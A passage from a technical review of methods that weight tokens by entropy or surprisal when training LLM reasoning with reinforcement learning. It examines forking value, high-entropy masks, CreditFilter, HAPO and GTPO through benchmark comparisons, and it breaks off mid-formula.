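The last row shows that near-certain tokens together held little of the forking value in these responses. The entropy bound could not establish this because there are thousands of such tokens. A method that ignores the least uncertain 60% of tokens loses very little forking value, at least in this model. Ignoring the least uncertain 80%, as the high-entropy mask does, loses more than a third of it in correct responses, according to this measurement.

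That figure is much less certain than it looks. Tokens ranked between 30% and 40% contribute about a fifth of all the forking value in correct responses, but the estimate for them is based on 400 positions and has a 95% interval of 0.0001 to 0.0016. Moving that estimate from the bottom of its interval to the top would lower the share of the top 20% from about 75% to 47%.

#### How much an uncertain token changes the chance of success

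The fork consequence is half the average squared gap in success between two differing draws, so doubling it and taking the square root gives a typical (root-mean-square) gap. In correct responses, this gap was about 14 percentage points for the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens, or about two tokens per response, and under 6 points for tokens ranked between 2.5% and 20%. In wrong responses, the gaps were about 6 and 2.5 points. Because the fork consequence uses squared gaps, it was about six times as large for the top 0.25% as for the 2.5% to 20% range in both kinds of response.

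Elsewhere, Zhao and colleagues describe the consequence as roughly flat. The data support this reasonably well over ranks 2.5–20%. Among the less uncertain tokens beyond the top 20%, two draws rarely differ, so there is little to measure. The estimated consequence there was more than twice as high as in the 2.5–20% range for correct responses and less than half as high for wrong ones, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a considerable trend in either direction.

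These gaps are far smaller than the 80-point gap in the invented choice of method, which had a forking value of 0.16. The most uncertain 0.25% of tokens in correct responses had an average forking value of 0.008. If each were either a fork of that size or irrelevant, only one in 20 would be a fork, and at ranks between 10% and 15%, about one in 260 would be. The average could equally come from many small effects, and a share of the total doesn't show which is the case. A credit weight based on average forking values is therefore accurate on average across a group of tokens but may be badly wrong for almost every token in it.

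Entropy is also a poor guide to which tokens matter across responses. In the first measurement, the top 2.5% of tokens had an average entropy of 3.65 nats in wrong responses and 2.49 in correct ones, yet their average forking value was about a quarter as large in the wrong responses. A likely reason is that once a solution has failed, the chance of success is close to zero whatever comes next, even though the policy may be very uncertain about how to continue. This fits the finding in *ACPO* that entropy rises after the first error. Ranking tokens by entropy across a whole batch would therefore give priority to many tokens in failed responses that have little effect.

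#### How far the measurement generalises

The forking values along a response should add up to $V(1-V)$ on average, but in the first measurement they added up to 2.4 times that amount for correct responses and 3.0 times for wrong ones. The absolute values are therefore too high, but the shares are still accurate if the values are inflated by the same factor at all ranks.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the first measurement on seven other models, with 60 to 120 responses each. On all of them, the fork probability fell steadily with entropy rank. That probability depends only on the output distribution, so it doesn't measure success. The trend in forking values was much less clear. In the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, the average was about the same for the top 10% of tokens (0.00031) as for those ranked between 10% and 40% (0.00034). Since the second group is three times as large, it would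 hold about three quarters of the total. With so few responses, this could be chance, but it means almost all the evidence for strong concentration in the highest-entropy tokens comes from one base model.

Credit methods run on a policy that keeps changing during training. Forking value can change too, because it depends on the policy's current probabilities and on how well the policy finishes a solution from each point. Zhao and colleagues tracked fork probability through training, but they measured forking value only on their base model before training and on the seven other models, which they did not train. Yeo and colleagues restarted only base models, on problems of moderate difficulty. They acknowledge that their method is reliable only to the extent that the model's uncertainty matches each decision's actual contribution.

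### Whether connecting words are decisions

The idea that uncertain tokens decide the answer is based in large part on which words tend to be uncertain. In the AIME responses that Wang and colleagues analysed, the most uncertain words were connectives and openers such as "however", "wait" and "assume". They call these words forking tokens because they think the words steer the reasoning towards one path or another.

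One experiment varied the temperature, a setting that flattens the next-token distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. One set of runs changed it only at uncertain tokens, those with entropy above 0.672 nats (the threshold for the top fifth), and kept it at 1 elsewhere. The other set did the reverse. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain tokens reduced accuracy on AIME more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the other tokens could make the model write nonsense, while raising it at the uncertain tokens gave much better results.

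Much of this difference would arise even if the uncertain tokens had no special influence. Halving the temperature turns a 70/30 choice into 84/16, but it turns 99.9/0.1 into 99.9999/0.0001. That change is negligible in practice, so lowering the temperature at near-certain tokens could hardly have hurt. Doubling the temperature turns 99.9/0.1 into about 97/3. Over a thousand such tokens, the expected number of slips rises from one to about 31, and a slip in a formula or in the middle of a word can spoil the text. The experiment shows that the model benefits from keeping some variety at uncertain positions, but it can't show which positions mattered because it changes thousands of them at once.

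He, Wu and Wang (2026) interpret the same words differently in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. They took 400 responses to 100 mathematics problems and, without changing the responses, recomputed the probability of every token after adding a verdict to the prompt. One verdict extravagantly praised the solution as correct, and the other condemned it as wrong. The probabilities of words such as "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore" changed the most, while those of digits and mathematical operators barely changed. They conclude that the large changes mark interchangeable wording.

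Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both verdicts, success and failure, 91–96% moved in the same direction under both. Real knowledge of the outcome could not have this effect. A token's ordinary probability is the average of its probabilities given success and given failure, weighted by the chance of each, so if one is higher than the ordinary probability, the other must be lower. Most of the changes must therefore be reactions to the added text. The same pattern appeared with three other pairs of prompts, including one that only briefly stated the outcome. This casts doubt on methods that obtain hindsight probabilities by putting outcome information in the prompt, such as the answer-aware weights of Hu and colleagues.

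He, Wu and Wang did not compare these changes with token entropy or test them by resampling continuations, so their results don't show that connectives have no influence. Digits also had less room to move, since a token that already has a probability of 99.9% can hardly become more likely. Both readings can be true of the same position. Suppose the policy has just reached a doubtful result and chooses its next word as follows:

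| Next word | Probability | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "But" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Wait" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "However" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Therefore" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The first three words all open a check of the result, and the fourth accepts it. The entropy is 1.31 nats and the forking value is 0.0036. If a single word replaced the first three, the entropy would fall to 0.33 nats and the forking value would stay the same. Three quarters of the entropy therefore comes from the choice between synonyms, although the position is a fork. Weighting by entropy would give this position four times the credit it would get if only one word for checking were natural.

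### Influence measured over whole sentences

One way to handle synonyms is to compare meanings. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 responses from a reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, to ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The responses averaged 144 sentences. At the start of each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations and counted only those whose first sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original, as measured with a model that converts sentences into numerical vectors. A sentence's counterfactual importance is the KL divergence between the distribution of final answers from these continuations and the distribution from continuations that kept the original sentence.

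Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked scored highest. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower. This partly supports the entropy account, because plans and changes of direction often begin with the words that Wang and colleagues found to be uncertain. But the scores measure the influence of a sentence's content, and the uncertain token may be an opening word that could have introduced several different plans.

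The ranking also depends on how the effect is measured. When Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. In one of their problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts from five digits of four bits each, which leads it towards 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. A sentence that multiplies five by four would strongly affect a forced answer, but the earlier decision to count four bits for every digit makes that sentence almost inevitable. Resampling can assign the effect to that decision because the policy regenerates everything after it.

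The score counts only replacements with a different meaning and leaves out how likely they were, so it resembles the fork consequence more than the forking value. A sentence that the model writes 99% of the time can score highly if the rare alternative would change the answer. The score also counts a change from one wrong answer to another, which has no effect on a right-or-wrong reward. Bogdan and colleagues did not compare the score with entropy, and 20 responses from one model are too few to show how often confident sentences are important.

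### Influence measured by changing one token

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared entropy directly with a measure of influence. To measure a token's influence, they replaced it with a padding symbol, left the rest of the finished response unchanged, and measured how much the model's distribution over final answers changed. A small change gave the token a low score. Training with this test on every token took 4.2 times the computing resources of GRPO when they processed the altered copies in parallel, and 18.7 times when they processed them one by one. A gradient-based approximation took 1.4 times the resources of GRPO.

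To check the scores, Li and colleagues used a test closer to resampling. In correct responses from Qwen2.5-7B, they swapped a token for the model's second choice and let the model finish the response, always taking the most likely next token. If the answer became wrong, they counted the original token as a causal pivot. Across 500 responses, the highest-scoring tokens included many more pivots than the most uncertain tokens did, at every percentage of tokens selected. The gradient approximation was also clearly better than entropy at identifying pivots.

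This is the most direct evidence that entropy misses influential tokens, but the test is biased toward tokens that the policy would almost never change. Suppose the model writes the digit 6 in "12 × 3 = 36" with 99.9% probability, and any other digit would make the answer wrong. The swap test counts that digit as a pivot. Because the policy almost never gets it wrong, its forking value is at most 0.001, compared with 0.16 for the choice of method. There is little reason to reinforce a digit that is already nearly certain. Some of the pivots that entropy missed are probably of this kind, and the published comparison doesn't separate them from pivots where the policy had a realistic alternative. The swap test also uses only one continuation per token, so it can't show whether the chance of success fell from 90% to 45% or to zero.

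Masking can give an early choice of method a low score even if that choice determined everything that followed, because the rest of the response stays in place and the model can still read the answer from the later lines. A number in the last calculation may score highly for the same reason that calculations did in the forced-answer test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a padding symbol in the middle of a sentence is unlike the model's usual input, and that a change in the model's answer distribution may not correspond to a change in reward.

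Confident mistakes remain the hardest case for all these designs. The swap test used only correct responses, so it could not find any. Ordinary resampling mostly reproduces them, as the 28 to 30 matching tokens in Yeo and colleagues' failed responses show. Zhao and colleagues forced alternatives that the policy would rarely have chosen, but they weighted each by its probability, so a rare but much better option barely changes the average. Their continuations could in principle show how often such an option exists. That would require reporting the gap between the best branch and the current chance of success, with enough continuations that the best branch isn't just the luckiest one.

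## Training experiments that select or weight tokens by entropy

Zhao and colleagues found that most of their base model's forking value was at its uncertain tokens. But a policy may not learn better when those tokens get more of the update, because every update changes the model's predictions at thousands of positions at once through shared parameters. Researchers test this by training the same model several times on the same problems with different token weights.

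### The high-entropy mask

In June 2025, Wang and colleagues trained models on only the most uncertain fifth of their tokens. Before each update, their method computes the entropy of every token in the batch, finds the threshold $\tau$ that the top 20% reach, and drops all other tokens from the DAPO objective:

$$J=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_{i,t}\mathbf{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\;\ell_{i,t}$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, $\ell_{i,t}$ is DAPO's usual clipped contribution, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for tokens at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest. Both runs otherwise use the same settings: 512 prompts per batch, 16 updates per batch, responses of up to 20,480 tokens and no entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

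| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| 14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| 32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Compared with training on all tokens, ignoring 80% of them did not hurt the smallest model and raised the largest model's AIME 2025 score by 11.04 points. The largest model, at 32B parameters, also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although it was trained on math problems. With 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, the sampling error of an AIME score is at most 2.3 points, so luck in sampling the answers is very unlikely to explain an 11-point gain. The results do not include the spread over repeated runs, so they cannot rule out luck in training.

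Training the 8B model on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy made it perform much worse. The size of the high-entropy group mattered less. The 8B model did about equally well with the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and clearly worse still with all tokens.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to exploration. Average entropy during training was highest when they kept the top 20% of tokens by entropy. It was lower from early in training when they kept the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens, and much lower when they kept the bottom 80%. They suggest that the 8B model was too small to benefit from more exploration. If exploration does explain the gains, the mask might work without assigning credit more accurately, just by removing updates that would have made the policy confident too soon.

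### Training on a random fifth of the tokens

Training on a random fifth of the tokens does nearly as well as training on all of them, so matching full training with a selected fifth does not by itself show that those tokens are responsible for the improvement. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a fresh random 20% of response tokens and reached an average accuracy of 42.60, compared with 43.55 for all tokens. Averaged over the last five checkpoints, the scores were 41.56 and 43.09.

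The reason is statistical. DAPO's gradient is an average over tokens, and the average of a large random sample is close to the average of the whole. Let $g$ be the full gradient, $p$ the fraction of tokens kept, $T$ the number of tokens in the update and $\bar V$ the average squared length of a single token's gradient. Li and colleagues derive the approximate cosine between the sampled gradient and the full one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions:

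$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{(1-p)\,\bar V}{p\,T\,\|g\|^2}}}$$

Token gradients largely cancel, so each one may be far longer than their average. If each is 100 times longer and the update has a million tokens, the gradient from a random fifth of the tokens has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the full gradient. With 10,000 tokens, about one long response, the similarity is only 0.45. A random subset also keeps some tokens from every response in the batch, along with that response's advantage, so it loses little information about which responses succeeded.

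Choosing tokens by entropy has no such guarantee, because it changes each position's share of the gradient in a systematic way. The random subset is therefore the right control. A selection rule has to beat it before its success says anything about the chosen tokens. In a second set of runs, with more training data and complete benchmarks, Li and colleagues compared the two directly:

| Tokens used | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
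|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| Most uncertain 20% | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |

The averages are too close to tell apart, given the spread over repeated runs. The mask did best on MATH and worst on AIME, whereas in the original experiments its largest gains were on AIME. A shorter length limit may explain the difference. Li and colleagues stopped responses at 8,192 tokens during training, and the masked 8B model of Wang and colleagues averaged 9,494 tokens on AIME 2024.

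#### Attention entropy is a different quantity

Li and colleagues obtained their best results with a measure whose name invites confusion. To process a token, a transformer combines information from earlier positions, using attention weights that add up to 1. Attention entropy is the entropy of those weights. With $a_{t,j}$ as the weight on position $j$, averaged over the attention heads of one layer, and $N_t$ as the number of visible positions, it is

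$$H^{\text{attn}}_t=-\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t}a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}$$

This measure is low when a token draws on a few earlier positions and high when it draws on many, regardless of how certain the policy is about what to write next. Across 97,995 tokens, its correlation with ordinary token entropy was −0.19, so each measure explains less than 4% of the variance in the other. Words such as "Maybe" and "Wait" tended to be uncertain but to draw on few positions, while "divide" and "minus" were predictable but drew on many.

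Training on the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable but scored only 31.72 on average. Training on the highest 20% failed in five of eight runs, with responses shrinking or reasoning breaking down. Keeping all tokens and gradually shifting the emphasis from low to high attention entropy worked better than either. This scheme averaged between 37.15 and 37.40, depending on which layer supplied the weights, compared with 34.39 for uniform weights. Reversing the order still gave an average of 36.85, though AIME accuracy fell from 9.75 to 3.78. These results suggest that uniform weights can be improved on, but they are not evidence about the policy's uncertainty over its next token.

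### Ranking tokens within each response

CreditFilter replaces the mask's sharp cutoff with a smooth curve and compares each token only with others in the same response. If a fraction $q$ of the response's tokens are at least as uncertain as a given token, counting the token itself, its credit weight is

$$w(q)=\max\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\big)$$

Zhao and colleagues set the width $\lambda$ to 0.10 and the floor $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 for correct responses, and $\lambda$ to 0.14 and $\varepsilon$ to zero for wrong ones. These settings make the average weight about 0.2 for both kinds of response.

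The method also damps the advantage of correct responses by multiplying it by the share of the group that failed, so if 12 of 16 responses are correct, the advantage of each correct one is cut to a quarter. A fallback moves all weights towards uniform when the batch's average entropy rises above 1.5 nats, and makes them fully uniform at 3 nats.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with CreditFilter and with DAPO, three times each, changing the order of the training problems. The table gives the accuracy in each pair of runs, averaged over the last three checkpoints.

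| Run | MATH500, CreditFilter | MATH500, DAPO | AIME 2024, CreditFilter | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2025, CreditFilter | AIME 2025, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87.6 | 83.0 | 33.8 | 24.4 | 27.7 | 17.7 |
| Second | 83.1 | 85.8 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 19.2 |
| Third | 87.2 | 66.0 | 36.0 | 16.3 | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| Average | 86.0 | 78.3 | 32.6 | 22.1 | 25.8 | 16.7 |

The average gains are 7.7, 10.5 and 9.1 points. Much of this comes from the third pair, in which DAPO did unusually badly. In the second pair, CreditFilter gained 2 to 3 points on AIME and lost 3 on MATH500. CreditFilter scored higher in all six AIME comparisons, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because there are only three pairs and their results vary so much. For AIME 2025, where the gains were most consistent, a 95% interval would run from about −6 to +25 points.

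#### Changing the order of the ranking

Zhao and colleagues then changed one component at a time, using the problem order of the first pair.

| Token weights | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| Random rank | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| Reversed rank | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| Rank across the batch | 82.6 | 26.4 | 19.4 |
| Top 20% of each response | 85.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
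| Both widths doubled | 72.2 | 21.8 | 19.0 |
| DAPO (uniform) | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |

When the rank was reversed, giving the most weight to the tokens the policy was surest of, entropy collapsed to 0.01 nats and accuracy fell by 16 to 18 points. With a random rank, the policy scored only 1 to 4 points above DAPO, so most of the gain in this run depended on ordering tokens by entropy. However, these are single runs, and CreditFilter's AIME 2024 score varied by 8 points with the order of the problems, about as much as the score dropped with random ranks.

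The exact shape of the weighting curve seems to matter little. Averaged over three runs per method, a hard cutoff that kept only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response scored 81.7 on MATH500, 34.7 on AIME 2024 and 26.1 on AIME 2025. These scores are close to CreditFilter's except on MATH500. The cutoff gives no weight to the confident tokens that end a correct solution, and more responses from the models trained with it reached the length limit without an answer.

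Doubling the widths hurt training far more than one would expect from the measured forking values. Zhao and colleagues score each weight curve by its squared cosine with the forking values, where 1 is a perfect match. The doubled widths score 0.57 for correct responses and 0.48 for wrong ones, while the hard cutoff scores 0.40 and 0.51. The two curves match the forking values about equally well, but the hard cutoff was 9 to 16 points more accurate in training. The match between the weights and the base model's forking values is therefore a poor predictor of what the policy will learn.

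#### Why ranking across a batch moves credit between responses

The base model's wrong responses have higher entropy throughout than its correct ones. If the tokens in each response are ranked from highest to lowest entropy, average entropy falls to about 1.5 nats 6% of the way down the ranking in correct responses, and about 17% of the way down in wrong ones. A single threshold of 1.5 nats for the whole batch would therefore keep roughly 6% of the tokens in a correct response and 17% in a wrong one.

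Suppose a correct response has 1,000 tokens and a wrong one has 3,000. Ranking tokens by entropy within each response and keeping the top 20% leaves 200 and 600 tokens, so the correct response still supplies a quarter of the total. Applying the common threshold leaves about 60 and 510, which cuts the correct response's share to about a tenth. The common threshold therefore reduces the influence of short, low-entropy correct responses on the update much more than that of long, high-entropy wrong ones.

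In CreditFilter, ranking tokens across the whole batch instead of within each response lowered scores by 5 to 8 points. Zhao and colleagues also tried both rankings with the top-20% rule in their DAPO setup. Selecting within each response scored 82.5, 32.2 and 26.3 on the three tests, and selecting across the batch scored 74.1, 19.3 and 14.9. But the original training script of Wang and colleagues, which also pools tokens from different responses, scored 82.7, 30.2 and 23.6 when they ran it. That script computes its threshold over 32 responses at a time and differs in several optimiser settings. These details evidently matter about as much as the choice between the two rankings.

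### Surprisal relative to entropy

An entropy mask ignores which token the policy drew. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, propose a rival signal that takes the draw into account, the relative surprisal index:

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1-\frac{-\log\pi(o_t)}{H_t}$$

The fraction is the drawn token's surprisal divided by the entropy at that position. Since entropy is the average surprisal, the fraction averages 1 and the index averages 0. Training keeps tokens whose index lies between −6 and an upper limit of 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the model. With a limit of 0.9, the kept tokens have a surprisal between 0.1 and 7 times the entropy. The table gives the fraction for a choice between two tokens.

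| Probabilities | Ratio, likelier token | Ratio, other token |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 0.32 | 7.1 |
| 99/1 | 0.18 | 82 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.13 | 874 |

The rule keeps the more likely token in every row and rejects the less likely one in all but the first. In a choice between two tokens, it discards a draw of the more likely token only when that token's probability is above about 99.99%, but it discards a draw of the less likely token whenever the split is more uneven than about 90/10. When the model is confidently wrong, the rule therefore discards the draw that could reveal the better option.

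In training, removing those draws seemed to help. Lv and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 base models on AIME and AMC problems:

| Model | GRPO | Most uncertain 20% | Relative surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.15 | 11.64 | 14.25 |
| 3B | 18.53 | 17.86 | 21.83 |
| 7B | 29.05 | 29.88 | 31.24 |

Nearly all of the gain came from AMC; AIME scores rose by less than a point. When the 3B model also trained on the very surprising draws, its score fell back to 18.45. Many of these draws are probably mistakes in responses that succeeded anyway, and reinforcing them teaches the policy to make more. Removing the upper limit instead gave a score of 19.14.

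The gains of 2 to 3 points were measured with the best of three upper limits for each model. Using any one of those limits for all three models would have given an average gain of 1.2 to 1.3 points. On the 7B model, the gain was 2.19 points with a limit of 0.8, 0.08 with 0.9 and 1.06 with 0.95. If the limit caused these differences, the gain would probably change more smoothly as the limit rose. Lv and colleagues used one random seed, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

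### Where the experiments agree

Four groups have compared the high-entropy mask with training on all tokens. Each group averaged its scores over its own benchmarks, so only the differences between the two methods are comparable across groups.

| Experiment | Model | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
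| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +4.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 34.4 | 34.4 | 0.0 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 12.2 | 11.6 | −0.5 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B | 18.5 | 17.9 | −0.7 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | 29.1 | 29.9 | +0.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, original script | Qwen3, 8B | 41.7 | 45.5 | +3.8 |

For models with up to 8 billion parameters, training with the entropy mask usually matches training on all tokens, and training on a random fifth of the tokens does nearly as well. The mask's clearest gains are on the 14B and 32B models, which only the original experiment tested.

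The evidence that a model learns little from near-certain tokens alone is much more consistent. Wang and colleagues got poor results when they trained on only the least uncertain 80% of tokens. Li and colleagues trained on the least uncertain 20%, and accuracy stayed close to zero on most benchmarks while responses shrank to almost nothing. Reversing CreditFilter's ranking was similarly harmful. These results fit the mathematical result that a near-certain token has little forking value. Entropy is therefore a good guide to which tokens training can leave out. It is less clear that leaving them out improves the policy, or that entropy can identify the important tokens among the rest.

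### Other explanations for the gains

Some large differences between runs have little to do with which tokens get credit. When CreditFilter uses random ranks, it reshuffles them at every step, so every token has the same expected weight of about 0.2. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor like this because it scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. On average, the random-rank run should therefore update the policy much like a run with damping and uniform weights. Yet the uniform run scored 71.3, 16.8 and 13.8 on the three tests, 8 to 14 points below the random-rank run. Either the gap is due to chance, or the random weights had a regularising effect, for example by adding noise that made Adam's steps smaller.

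Some of CreditFilter's advantage may also come from repairing a DAPO baseline whose settings were not working well. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain DAPO brought Qwen3-8B-Base to 89.2 on MATH500, 33.3 on AIME 2024 and 25.4 on AIME 2025, about what CreditFilter achieved with the same model and training problems. The comparison is inexact because these DAPO scores come from the best checkpoint, while CreditFilter's are averaged over late checkpoints.

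Policies trained with entropy weights also tend to write more. The mask lengthened responses by 24% on the 32B model, 61% on the 14B model and 37% on the 8B model. CreditFilter's policy wrote 2.8 to 4.3 times as many tokens as DAPO's before first stating its answer. When Zhao and colleagues cut all responses at 4,000 tokens, CreditFilter scored lower than DAPO on all three tests, and it scored higher only at limits of 8,000 tokens or more. Extra length can't fully explain the accuracy gains, because the masked 8B model wrote much more without becoming much more accurate, and selection by relative surprisal raised accuracy with shorter responses. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over three DAPO responses scored 26.4, compared with 33.8 for a single CreditFilter response, even though the three responses used more tokens.

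Longer responses also mean more training data. Over 400 steps, CreditFilter trained on 6.04 billion tokens, 2.1 times DAPO's 2.87 billion. Zhao and colleagues continued the DAPO run for another 200 steps, which barely changed its accuracy. When each had trained on about 4.2 billion tokens, CreditFilter led by 2.1, 4.3 and 4.6 points, roughly half its lead at 400 steps.

The entropy weights also change how far each update moves the policy. Zhao and colleagues trained for five more steps from each of three checkpoints of the CreditFilter run, once with the entropy weights and once with uniform ones. The entropy weights moved the policy 1.4 to 2.3 times as far, measured by KL divergence, although the parameters moved no further. The extra movement was spread over the whole response rather than concentrated on the most uncertain tokens. Starting from a DAPO checkpoint, the entropy weights moved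 the policy only 0.86 times as far as uniform ones, so the effect depends on the policy's earlier training. A uniform run with a higher learning rate might have gained some of the same benefit, but Zhao and colleagues used the same rate in all their runs.

Most of the main gains were measured on AIME, which has only 30 problems per test. All four groups trained on mathematics, and nearly all the models were from the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B, but the base model solved only about 1% of the training problems, so they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Training with the mask then beat full training, but both runs scored so low on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues consider the result less convincing than those for Qwen.

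## Training experiments that treat successes and failures differently

In an example from Yeo and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base tried 32 times to find the minimum of $x^4+4y^2+4z^4$ when $x$, $y$ and $z$ are positive and $xyz=2$. In 28 attempts, it used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, repeatedly replacing $x^4y^2z^4$ with $(xyz)^4$, and got the wrong answer every time. The other four attempts used Lagrange multipliers, and one reached the correct answer of 16.

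The high-entropy mask, CreditFilter and asymmetric weighting all give more weight to uncertain tokens in successful responses. In failed responses, the high-entropy mask and CreditFilter put most of the penalty on uncertain tokens. Asymmetric weighting instead penalises confident tokens most, because a mistake that the model makes in 28 of 32 attempts is probably one it makes confidently.

### The case for penalising uncertain tokens

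He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one kind of token at a time. They divided tokens by whether the response was correct and by whether the token's entropy was above the average for that prompt's responses. In each experiment, only one of the four groups contributed to the update. Training lasted 120 steps, with eight responses to each of 256 mathematics problems per step, and the results are averages over two runs. On AIME 2024, they found the following:

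- **Correct, uncertain:** single-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts both kept improving.
- **Correct, confident:** entropy collapsed. The policy took 5.5 times as many steps to match the single-attempt accuracy of the policy trained on uncertain tokens, and ended 12% behind it over 32 attempts. With 256 attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.
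- **Wrong, uncertain:** entropy stayed higher than when training on correct responses, and accuracy improved.
- **Wrong, confident:** entropy also stayed higher and accuracy improved, but training on uncertain tokens converged about 1.5 times as fast and reached higher accuracy.

He et al. argue that confident tokens in a failed response, such as the notation for a fraction or the words "The answer is", are often correct. Penalising them adds noise without correcting the reasoning.

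The difference in speed is weaker evidence than it seems. For the same advantage, the update from a token sampled with probability 0.99 is a fiftieth as large as the update from one sampled with probability 0.5. Training on confident tokens alone would therefore probably be slower even if every penalty were deserved.

To turn these findings into a training method, He and colleagues adjust the advantage in proportion to how far a token's entropy $H_t$ lies from the group's mean $\mu$, measured in standard deviations $\sigma$:

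$$\hat A_t^{\text{HAPO}}=\hat A+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat A)\;\mathrm{sg}\!\left[\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{H_t-\mu}{\sigma},-\frac{|\hat A|}{\varphi},\frac{|\hat A|}{\varphi}\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\varphi=2$. If one of four responses is correct, each of its tokens gets credit between 1.56 and 1.91 instead of 1.73, and each token in the wrong responses gets between −0.52 and −0.64 instead of −0.58. So the most uncertain tokens get at most 1.22 times the credit of the most confident ones.

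HAPO averaged 48.6 on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 47.2 for DAPO and 47.9 for the high-entropy mask. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, HAPO scored 57.0, compared with 55.1 for DAPO and 53.7 for the mask.

He and colleagues also removed the adjustment from one group of tokens at a time. The 7B model's average fell to 47.2 without the extra penalty on uncertain tokens, and to 47.7 with the full penalty restored on confident tokens. Both drops are in the direction the theory predicts, but raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.3 also lowered the average, to 47.3. Differences of about a point are therefore not strong evidence about which tokens should be penalized more.

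### The case for penalising confident tokens

Tan and colleagues use inverse entropy to set penalties in GTPO. If $m_t$ failed responses are long enough to have a token at position $t$, the reward for that token in failed response $j$ is

$$\tilde r_{j,t}=-\alpha_1-\alpha_2\,\frac{m_t/H_{j,t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m_t}1/H_{k,t}}$$

with $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=0.1$. Suppose two failed responses have entropies of 0.05 and 0.5 at the same position. The confident token gets −1.18 and the uncertain one −1.02. In successful responses, the bonus is proportional to entropy instead.

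GTPO normalises the rewards for successes and failures separately. In the list of failure rewards, tokens from successful responses count as zero. If half the tokens come from successes, the two penalties in the example become −1.14 and −0.85. Without the zeros, the advantages of tokens from failed responses would average zero, and training would reinforce the uncertain tokens among them.

This formula matches tokens across responses by position alone, so if the 200th token is a bracket in one response and a choice of method in another, it compares the two. Tan and colleagues' implementation uses geometric means and appears to compare tokens within a response instead.

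On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 16.7% accuracy over 32 attempts when trained with GTPO, compared with 13.3% with DAPO. The 32B model averaged 26.9% with GTPO and 21.7% with DAPO. Its gain on AIME 2024 was smaller, from 34.1% with DAPO to 35.2% with GTPO. In all three comparisons, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts was about 10 points higher with GTPO. These are the best scores reached during training. Tan and colleagues did not test the penalty rule separately from the bonus for uncertain successes.

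#### EAPO's nine combinations

EAPO's rescaled entropy $h_t$ is 0 at or below the batch's 10th percentile and 1 at or above its 90th. With $s=1$ for a positive advantage and $s=-1$ for a negative one, the credit weight in a response of $T$ tokens is

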